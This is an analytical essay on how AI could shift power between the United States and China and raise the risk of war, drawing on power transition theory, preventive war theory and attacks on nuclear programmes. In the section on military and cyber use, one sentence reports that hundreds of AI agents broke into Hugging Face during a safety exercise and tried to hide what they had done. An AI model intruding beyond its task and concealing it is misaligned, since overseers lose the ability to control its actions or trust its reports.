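A government that can survive unrest may still start wars, and how many it starts seems to depend on who can punish its leader. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) distinguishes autocracies where party officials or other insiders can remove a leader whose foreign policy goes wrong from what she calls personalist regimes, where nobody can reliably restrain or punish the leader. The people who rise to power in personalist regimes also tend to be unusually willing to use force.

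She found that civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas also have insiders who can punish the leader, but those insiders are officers, who are less sceptical of force than civilian officials. *Checks and Balances*, a textbook chapter that uses her data, treats contemporary China as an example of an autocracy with several centres of power. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Butler, 2004) cites earlier work that found a similar pattern, with single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and personalist ones more prone to conflict.

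Iraq's Saddam Hussein fits the description of a personalist leader. He invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and remained in power after both wars ended badly. Argentina's junta, by contrast, removed its leader within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982.

The effect of AI on war would therefore depend on which people it replaced. If AI protected China's Communist Party from protesters but senior officials could still restrain the leader, Weeks's findings would give little reason to expect more conflict. If AI meant the leader no longer needed those officials, China would become more like the regimes that start the most disputes. China moved towards personal rule without AI in 2018, when it abolished presidential term limits.

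In the earlier case where a bargain was possible, peace was worth up to 0.64 to Borland, and war was worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 after subtracting its cost. If nobody could remove Borland's ruler, he might feel only a fifth of that cost, because machines do much of the fighting and he has no voters or colleagues to answer to. War would then be worth 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68 to him, more than peace, and he would attack.

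This reasoning is weaker for a nuclear war, which could kill the ruler himself. Weeks also studied the start of militarised disputes, which include threats and small clashes as well as wars, so her results don't show that personalist leaders are more likely to fight another nuclear power. They are better evidence that such leaders would risk a limited strike or attack a weaker neighbour.

Secure rulers might have advantages in bargaining. They have less need to start a war to rally support, and a rival doesn't have to worry that the next election will bring in someone who breaks the agreement. But a promise from a ruler whom nobody can punish is only as reliable as his wish to keep it. Patell and Guest looked for ways to make American restraint believable, and several of those ways relied on officials or legislators who could say no. A government that had replaced those people with AI would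 find it harder to reassure a frightened rival.

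## How far AI has shifted power between states by late 2026

Each of the four views depends on how far and how quickly AI moves power between states. If one economy outgrows another by 2 per cent a year, the ratio of their sizes doubles in about 35 years. At 20 per cent a year, it doubles in under four. The government of the slower-growing economy has decades to find allies and strike bargains in the first case, but in the second it could fall far behind in less time than it takes to build a submarine.

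National economies still look like the slow case. From 2023 to 2025 China reported growth of about 5 per cent a year, while the United States grew by 2 to 3 per cent. China has the weaker AI models, and its lead in growth was larger in the 2010s. At market exchange rates, however, China's economy fell from about three-quarters of the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2024, largely because of changes in currencies and prices. Both trends can be explained without AI. But a shift in power could begin years before it showed up in GDP, so the earlier steps matter too.

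### How AI becomes state power

A country can lead in AI models without leading in national power, and recent works disagree about what connects the two. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, assumes that AGI exists or is close. It describes five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and wider political effects. These effects are not automatic, because a state would have to use AGI for particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and Stokes thinks this could sometimes be unworkable. Loss of control or political upheaval could also weaken the country that got AGI first.

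Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts more weight on how the technology develops. If models keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power, he thinks superintelligence could arrive soon and transform the strategic landscape. If progress needs new breakthroughs, he expects the effects to be slower and harder to foresee. He also treats the companies that build AI as powers in their own right.

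*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* criticises scholars for treating AI as a single capability or as something that affects one sector, when it could change how fast each source of a state's power grows. To measure a state's power, power transition theorists usually multiply its population by its economic output per person and its political capacity, which is roughly the government's ability to draw resources from its people. If AI raised a state's output by 20 per cent, but so much of the profit went abroad that political capacity fell by 20 per cent, the state would end up 4 per cent weaker (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

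If an American company announced AGI tomorrow, Stokes would ask which jobs it could do more cheaply than people. Segal would also ask whether the company or the government controlled it, and whether the AGI could help build its successor. Under power transition theory, the balance of power would stay the same until the American economy or the government's capacity changed.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

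American models have led the research organisation Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI, since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article that opposes the American policy of denying China technology, says the gap has shrunk to two or three months.

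Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, claimed about 3 per cent in October. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gives 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026).

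These percentages are misleading, as the Stanford figure of 2.7 per cent shows. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces that figure to Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. Arena's predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model would not change them, but it would reduce the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

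A gap in months is more useful here, because it shows how long the leader has before its rival catches up. It also suggests that the lead has had little effect on the balance of power so far. If AI adds 2 percentage points to both countries' annual growth but one of them starts seven months later, the late starter ends up about 1 per cent poorer relative to its rival, and the difference then stops growing. Even if AI added 20 points, the loss would be about 11 per cent. AI could cause a power transition between rivals of very different size only if the gap between their models widened or one country used AI much better than the other.

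### Computing power and investment

The American lead is much larger in chips and money than in models.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, late 2026 | | | about 16 to 1 | 80,000 Hours |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | 75% of world total | 15% of world total | 5 to 1 | Segal |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 (projected) | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 to 1 | Heffernan |
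| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 | Heffernan |

The two ratios for computing power come from different measures, so they don't show that the American advantage tripled. The figure for private investment leaves out most of the money that Chinese governments put into AI through state funds. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

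A lead of six or seven months is surprisingly small if the United States has sixteen times the computing power. Heffernan reports an explanation from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimated that this advantage should give the United States a lead of about thirteen months, or about three months for each doubling of computing power. It says Chinese developers close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

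If this is right, China's position depends partly on access to American models, and American companies could widen the gap by blocking that access. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons the gap could reach nine months. American critics have accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distillation and of training on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

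China has the advantage in other things AI needs. China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and it accounted for 54 per cent of industrial robot installations in 2024, according to The Cipher Brief. These advantages could matter more than chips if AI's main economic effect is in manufacturing.

### Adoption and productivity

The American bank JPMorganChase thinks the United States is betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting more on wide adoption, cheap models and AI in physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's approach to both government policy and constraints on the industry. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is less central to Chinese developers than to Silicon Valley, and may remain so.

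Cheap Chinese models are already popular outside China. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes a test in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba, though OpenAI's budget model cost only $4.35. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash use Chinese models on local servers. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model.

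These sales strengthen Chinese companies but also make American firms more productive, so they don't clearly shift power towards China. User counts are also hard to interpret, because they don't measure how much work gets done with the chatbots. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

Evidence on firms suggests that AI use has spread faster than the profits from it. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 per cent of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39 per cent reported any effect on company-wide earnings. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report gives productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent. No large economy has grown that much because of AI, so gains of this size must be limited to particular kinds of work.

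AI can make some workers much more productive while raising a country's output only slightly. If it makes its users 30 per cent more productive, and half the workers in a fifth of the economy use it, national output rises by 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5). Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. If the United States kept gaining at that rate and China gained nothing, the ratio of US to Chinese output would take more than two centuries to double. These workers might also lose their jobs instead of producing more.

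### Military and cyber use

The American and Chinese armed forces both use AI, but there is little public evidence of how much it helps them fight. Segal reports that Anthropic's Claude supported American military operations in Iran. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says he thinks China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

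A lead in AI models may give a state power sooner in hacking than in other areas, because new software doesn't need new factories or years of military training. The American lead also seems larger in hacking than on general tests. Businessweek thought Kimi K3 had practically matched Anthropic's best model, but a joint American and British assessment found it well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities, according to Heffernan. 80,000 Hours expects that within months China will have a model equal to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that first raised serious national security concerns. A lead that short would be most useful if a crisis happened to begin before it ended.

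A state also has to control the AI it has built. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents using OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. The agents showed considerable ability, but neither OpenAI nor the United States had chosen to attack the company.

### Private laboratories

Companies hold most of America's AI power. According to Segal, the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, while private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He cites OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do, and they could cut a weaker state off from AI in a dispute over tax or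 content.

American AI companies have limited power over their own government. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, even though the armed forces were using its model. El Financiero notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported some form of slowdown in AI development, but neither the US nor the Chinese government seems willing to slow down. A company's lead therefore adds to national power only to the extent that the state can direct or tax the company.

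Companies can also affect how far behind or ahead a government thinks it is. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used fear of China to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Some of the people making these arguments believe them. But a government that gets its view of a rival from companies with something to sell may overestimate the danger. That could strengthen the case for preventive war, which depends on what leaders expect.

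### Countries without their own models

Other countries may not be as far behind as their lack of AI laboratories suggests. Many developers, especially in China, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer later withdraws it.

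A country that has an AI model still needs chips and electricity to run it, and may not get the next one. Segal doubts that most countries can achieve "AI sovereignty", meaning control of their own AI from chips to software. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to specialise in part of the supply chain, and to gain more from using AI widely than from inventing it. If AI becomes able to improve itself quickly, Segal thinks they will never catch up. Poorer states have even fewer options.

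### Chip controls

The United States has tried to preserve its lead by limiting China's access to chips. China can buy Nvidia's H200, one step below the company's best chip, under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own, and that he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

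Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by an American law firm, explains how it works:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of processing power to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country.
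- The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites.
- If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew.
- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too, though American companies there are exempt if they report every month.

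The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands, so the rule would stop Chinese companies from renting enough to train a leading model unless the government agreed. Existing operators have 90 days to get a licence, so the effects will not be clear before 2027.

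China threatened countermeasures the next day. Its means of pressure include control of rare earths and minerals such as gallium and germanium (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

In terms of preventive war theory, chip controls may keep the United States from becoming the state that expects to be weaker later, but they can put China in that position instead. Stokes goes further and wants American officials to rehearse when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes his warning that bombing data centres would be the most dangerous option. He thinks an AGI project would be harder to monitor than a nuclear one, since most of what it needs, including chips and data centres, has ordinary civilian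 uses. Governments would therefore also struggle to know when to act.

### Talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks. In September they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the US statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange was due in November.

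That month Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. A spoken promise with no means of inspection does little to solve the commitment problem, though it could make it easier to object to automating nuclear weapons.

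The incident channel is also unfinished. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports an agreement in principle to explore one, but its scope is still unclear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without being told to. A quick call could stop the victim from mistaking this for a deliberate attack, but it would not reassure a government that feared falling behind.

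The next meeting between the two leaders is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Forecasts

Segal reports that many leaders of the main AI laboratories expect the current approach to keep working, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. In 2025, Brundage made a forecast about computer-based work that runs to the end of 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades.

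Surveys of researchers give later dates, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116. The survey also predates the systems behind the recent forecasts.

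Measured AI progress has been fast but steady. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first models designed to reason step by step came out in September 2024. An intelligence explosion should make scores rise faster and faster, so the steady pace is some evidence that one has not begun. However, a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of economic output or military strength.

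The gap in AI between the United States and China matters more for the balance of power than the date of AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead allows, so they should make that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough, because Americans worry about China's electricity, robots and talent even when its models are behind. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none of them had a clear answer.

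## Whether shifts in power between states have led to war

No AI-driven shift in power has gone on long enough to show whether it would lead to war, so the evidence must come from earlier shifts with other causes. Most researchers have tallied the outcomes when one great power caught up with another. A smaller group has tested whether states attack rivals they expect to grow stronger, a question closer to the worry about AI.

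### Counting power transitions

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958. He expected war when a rising state that disliked the international order became as powerful as the state that had created it. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea on pairs of leading powers from 1860 onwards, dividing the time into periods of about twenty years. They measured power by national output, and treated two states as equal once the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger one's power.

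| Balance of power | Pairs that fought | Pairs that stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 | 4 |
| Equal, but neither overtook the other | 0 | 6 |
| One overtook the other | 5 | 5 |

If overtaking had nothing to do with war, there would be less than a 2 per cent chance that all five pairs that fought would be in the bottom row. But the five pairs come from only four wars (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars), and pairs from the same war are not independent evidence. Half of the overtakings also happened without war.

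The best-known count of how often such shifts have led to war is by Graham Allison of Harvard, who popularised the phrase "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger that a rising power poses to a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which summarises the cases in his book *Destined for War* (2017), finds that twelve of its sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century ended in war. The exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France with reunified Germany.

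Twelve wars in sixteen cases is 75 per cent, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as a case. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that Allison's team looked for every rivalry since 1500 that leading histories describe as one between a rising and a ruling power. It acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power. A replication by students and faculty at New York University found that the project never formally defined "rising" and "ruling" powers. The team's sources included books such as Jack Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System*, and histories of war and rivalry may give little space to cases in which one state overtook another peacefully. If the list has missed eight peaceful cases, the true rate is 50 per cent. The Belfer Center replies that selection bias doesn't arise when a list includes every case, but nobody can check that the list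 is complete without a definition of what belongs on it.

The list also has no comparison group. Its contest between the Habsburgs and the Ottomans includes wars from 1526 to 1699. The great powers fought each other so often in that period that a war somewhere in those 170 years is weak evidence of the effect of a power shift. Organski and Kugler's test does have a comparison group, because it includes pairs of states whose ranking didn't change. Most wars have other causes in any case. Of the 95 interstate wars since 1816 in the Correlates of War list, the Belfer Center finds that only six meet its criteria.

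Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same centuries of history. They found that power transitions were remarkably rare, seldom resulted from unequal economic growth and were mostly peaceful. They also found that no state had been able to run the international system for long at the expense of the other major powers, so there was rarely a dominant state to overtake. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Allison includes any rising state that threatened to displace a ruling one, even if it never did, so many of his cases are power shifts that stopped short of a transition. For example, the Soviet Union never overtook the United States, and Japan was much weaker than the United States when it attacked Pearl Harbor.

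Steve Chan's *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) criticises both Allison and power transition theory for how they code individual wars. Chan points out that Germany attacked the Soviet Union, which he considers the weaker state, while Japan attacked the stronger United States, so the balance between two states does not seem to decide whether they fight. He also objects to treating the world wars as contests between Britain and Germany for world leadership. Levy agrees with this objection in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a debate on the book. Germany's naval race with Britain was largely over by 1912, and in 1914 its leaders were more worried about Russia. Recoding that case would leave Allison's total at twelve wars, but Germany would be the state that feared decline rather than the challenger.

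Whether a transition has happened can even depend on how power is measured. Patrick Rhamey, a power transition researcher, notes in the same debate that the Correlates of War index of national capabilities has China passing the United States in the late 1990s. By that measure, the two countries have been at peace for more than 25 years since the transition. Rhamey thinks the index is misleading because it doesn't measure how well a government can use its resources or send its forces abroad. His own field has also made poor forecasts, with some researchers using output adjusted for local prices and expecting China to be ahead by 2020.

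Rhamey and Tadeusz Kugler defend the theory by pointing out that it claims only that war becomes more likely, especially if one of the two states is dissatisfied with the international order. Because there have been so few great-power transitions, researchers have also tested the theory on smaller states and regional rivalries. According to Rhamey, these tests consistently find that states of roughly equal power are more likely to fight. This is a good answer to the complaint that there are too few cases, although most of the states in the larger samples are unlike the United States and China. The theory's claim about dissatisfaction is less well tested. Researchers have tried to measure dissatisfaction by comparing countries' alliances or borrowing costs, but they haven't agreed on a method, and most tests leave it out.

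Allison accepts that sixteen cases are too few for statistics. Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that an appendix to *Destined for War* discusses this objection. Allison answers that he wanted to explore a pattern rather than establish a law, and he believes that leaders can avoid war. But readers can easily take his count of twelve wars in sixteen cases as the odds of a war between the United States and China. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate of war could be between about 50 and 90 per cent. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* adds that the rate for a class of rivalries does not give the probability of war between two particular states.

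The United States and China also differ from most of the sixteen pairs because both have nuclear weapons. Twelve of Allison's fourteen rivalries before 1945 ended in war, but neither of the two since then has. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) cites the peaceful end of the Cold War as a reason to hope that the next major shift in power will be peaceful too. It argues that one country's monopoly on an unstoppable offensive technology could change this, but considers such a monopoly unlikely soon because advanced technology spreads quickly. The end of the Cold War is an imperfect precedent, though, because the Soviet Union declined and no state overtook the United States, which therefore had no reason to start a preventive war.

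Talk of a transition might affect what leaders do. Chan worries that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ayşe Zarakol, another contributor to the debate, compares it to astrology in sixteenth-century courts, where people believed that a meeting of Jupiter and Saturn could identify a ruler of the world. The belief was false, but it affected politics because rulers and their subjects shared it. Yuan-kang Wang replies that a warning can also make leaders careful, and notes Xi Jinping's 2014 statement that countries should work together to avoid the trap. Either effect could occur with AI, since leaders have little except forecasts to rely on.

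### Which side attacks first

The theory of preventive war predicts that the declining state will attack before its rival overtakes it. Power transition theory predicts that the rising state will attack. Organski first expected it to do so before it caught up, but he and Kugler later found that it attacked afterwards. A study twenty years after theirs again placed the greatest danger before the rising state caught up.

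Levy finds an early attack by the challenger hard to explain, because the declining state has the better reason to hurry. But Rhamey cites Douglas Lemke's 2003 work as evidence that dominant powers seldom attack first. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues instead that major wars usually begin when a state with a strong army fears a steep decline. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies on Copeland for its claim that states have historically turned to preventive war, but the record is more divided than that claim suggests.

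Some of the disagreement comes from cases where both sides had reasons to fight. In 1870 France declared war on Prussia, which had just overtaken it in iron and steel production. The Belfer Center describes this as a preventive war that France was confident of winning. But Prussia's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, also wanted the war. He expected a French attack to drive the southern German states into a union with Prussia, so he edited a telegram to provoke one. France lost, and the war created the united Germany that French leaders had hoped to prevent.

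A dominant state may also fail to notice its challenger in time. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that rising states often accommodate the strongest state early on to avoid its hostility, which makes the future challenger hard to identify. The same could happen with AI if the most important advances came from a company or country that nobody was watching.

### Tests of preventive war

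A successful preventive war stops the power shift that caused it, so a researcher who looks only at shifts that happened will record a war with no shift behind it. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson, 2015) instead estimates how much power each state could have expected to lose to the other. It finds that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger, as the theory predicts.

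A large expected shift can greatly increase the risk of war and still leave peace much more likely, because war between any two states is rare. In a hypothetical case, if two states had a one in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year and a large expected shift tripled it, their chance of war over twenty years would rise from about 2 to 6 per cent. An estimate made from historical data may also differ from what leaders believed at the time.

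Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) asks why a state would risk provoking a preventive war. It argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see that decision being made, the threat of attack will normally deter the state. The danger of preventive war comes from programmes that a state might be able to finish in secret.

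Suppose Borland thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Aven is secretly building a decisive weapon. Borland's spies would detect such a project only 40 per cent of the time, and they find nothing. The chance that the project exists falls to about 20 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.88). If Borland would lose 0.5 if Aven got the weapon and 0.08 by attacking to prevent it, the expected loss from waiting is 0.10, so Borland attacks. There is an 80 per cent chance that Aven has no such project. If the spies could detect a project 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance that it exists to about 4 per cent and the expected loss from waiting to 0.02. Borland would stay at peace, and Aven would have less reason to start a project.

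Debs and Monteiro also find that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit states that aren't arming, because the attacker needs less evidence to justify them. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The American government could not rule out a secret nuclear programme, and investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991. The paper combines a mathematical model with one detailed case, so it shows how uncertainty can cause a war but not how often it does.

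This argument applies better to some parts of AI than to others. A government can decide not to train a particular model, so inspections that would reveal the training could deter the government from starting it. Gradual adoption of AI by thousands of firms is more like ordinary economic growth. Aven could not easily stop it to reassure Borland, and better information would do little to remove Borland's fear.

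### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The nearest precedent for attacking a rival's AI project is an attack on a nuclear programme. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if the two had fought before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if the two governments' foreign policies were far apart.

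In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a more determined programme in secret. Iraq had still not built a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

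Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007 but did not admit it until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor. Both governments' silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, and there is no sign that it rebuilt the site. The strike is the best historical example of the quiet attack that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for AI. Israel had a single target, and Syria seems to have had few means of replacing it.

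Iran's nuclear program was harder to attack because it had several sites, one deep inside a mountain, and thousands of trained people. Over about fifteen years, Iran's enemies sabotaged the program, including with the Stuxnet virus, and killed several of its scientists. In June 2025, Israel bombed the nuclear sites and killed senior commanders, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. The fighting lasted twelve days and killed roughly a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel.

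Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer check what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attack damaged the programme but also made it harder to monitor, and in Debs and Monteiro's model this lack of visibility makes another attack more likely. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger bombing campaign, with aims that went beyond the nuclear programme.

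Sabotage could take the place of war in the earlier example of Borland and Aven. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not prevent open attacks, partly because Iran could repair the damage. A country with many data centres and experienced AI researchers would resemble Iran more than Syria in its ability to recover.

The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before 1949 or the Chinese one before 1964, although American officials discussed attacking both. China, a dictatorship that had fought American troops in Korea, met the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identify. Their study counts serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks, so it can explain why American officials considered one, but it is less useful for explaining why they decided against it.

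Fear of retaliation helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet or North Korean nuclear programs. In the late 1940s, it had few atomic bombs and poor information about Soviet sites, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in response. American intelligence also expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, so the government thought it had more time. In 1994, President Clinton considered bombing a North Korean reactor, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and he negotiated instead.

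The United States tolerated China's nuclear programme largely because officials did not expect the bomb to shift power much. They asked the Soviet Union about joint action against the programme in 1963 and got no encouragement. A State Department study the next year argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the military balance. A month before China's first test, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

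Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel attacked them, whereas the United States and China could both retaliate with theirs. But leaders who believed that AGI would be decisive could not dismiss it the way Johnson's advisers dismissed a small Chinese arsenal. The precedents suggest that a smaller country with no nuclear weapons and only one or two important data centres would be in much greater danger of attack than the United States or China.

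### Why Britain accepted American primacy

Britain's response to the rise of the United States is the most useful peaceful case, because the United States clearly overtook Britain. According to the Belfer Center, American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s and that of the whole British Empire by 1916. The American navy's tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910.

In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and fear of war with Britain caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. The next January the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned his finance minister that a war with America in the near future had become more than a possibility. Instead, Britain gave way in a series of disputes over borders, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. By the end of 1903 it had accepted American supremacy in the western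 hemisphere and received little in return.

Power transition theorists argue that the United States had no reason to fight Britain because it was satisfied with the order Britain had created. They point to the two countries' similar political institutions, the profits British investors made in America and American detachment from European politics. Levy finds this plausible and concludes that the case does not contradict power transition theory, though he thinks it is a problem for Allison's theory. The explanation risks circular reasoning, however. Rhamey warns against treating China's lack of aggression as proof that it is satisfied, and the same warning applies to the United States in 1900, whose politicians had been willing to threaten war over Venezuela.

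A second explanation is that Britain had more dangerous rivals. Germany was nearer than the United States and was building a fleet that alarmed the British government. Britain also made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, although Japan and Russia had little in common with Britain politically. This suggests that Britain was reducing its commitments wherever it could, and would have sought a settlement with the United States even without a shared language and similar institutions.

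Britain also expected to lose a war with the United States. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote in 1901 that the Americans could easily afford a larger fleet than Britain's, and that he "would never quarrel with the United States if I could possibly avoid it". In 1904 the navy's senior officer told his minister that there was no point in preparing for such a war because it would end in an "overwhelming and humiliating defeat". Britain had no potential allies in the western hemisphere. Under preventive war theory, its chance of winning was already too low to make fighting worthwhile.

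Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War forty years earlier to reduce the United States to "manageable proportions". By the time the threat from America's rise was obvious, Britain could no longer stop it. His regret is strong evidence that friendship alone did not keep the peace.

Britain held back mostly because it faced a threat from Germany and had poor prospects in a war with the United States. The concessions were probably bearable because the United States wanted only to control its own hemisphere and did not threaten Britain itself, so Britain could expect to live tolerably after the transition. Britain also had about thirty years to get used to the change. The Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, which divided the lands outside Europe between Portugal and Spain, was stable for a different reason. The Pope could threaten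 to excommunicate a king who broke it, which made each side's promise easier to believe.

The United States and China have no authority like the Pope to enforce an agreement, and no common rival that both fear more than they fear each other. The closest substitute for such a rival would be a shared fear of losing control of AI, which could give both governments a reason to limit their competition. Britain was also giving up influence in distant places, whereas a settlement between the United States and China would have to cover Taiwan and its chip factories.

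## Whether labour-saving technology has led to unrest

Machines put people out of work long before AI, so there is good evidence on whether job losses lead to unrest, and some on how governments responded. The best-studied case is English farming around 1830.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

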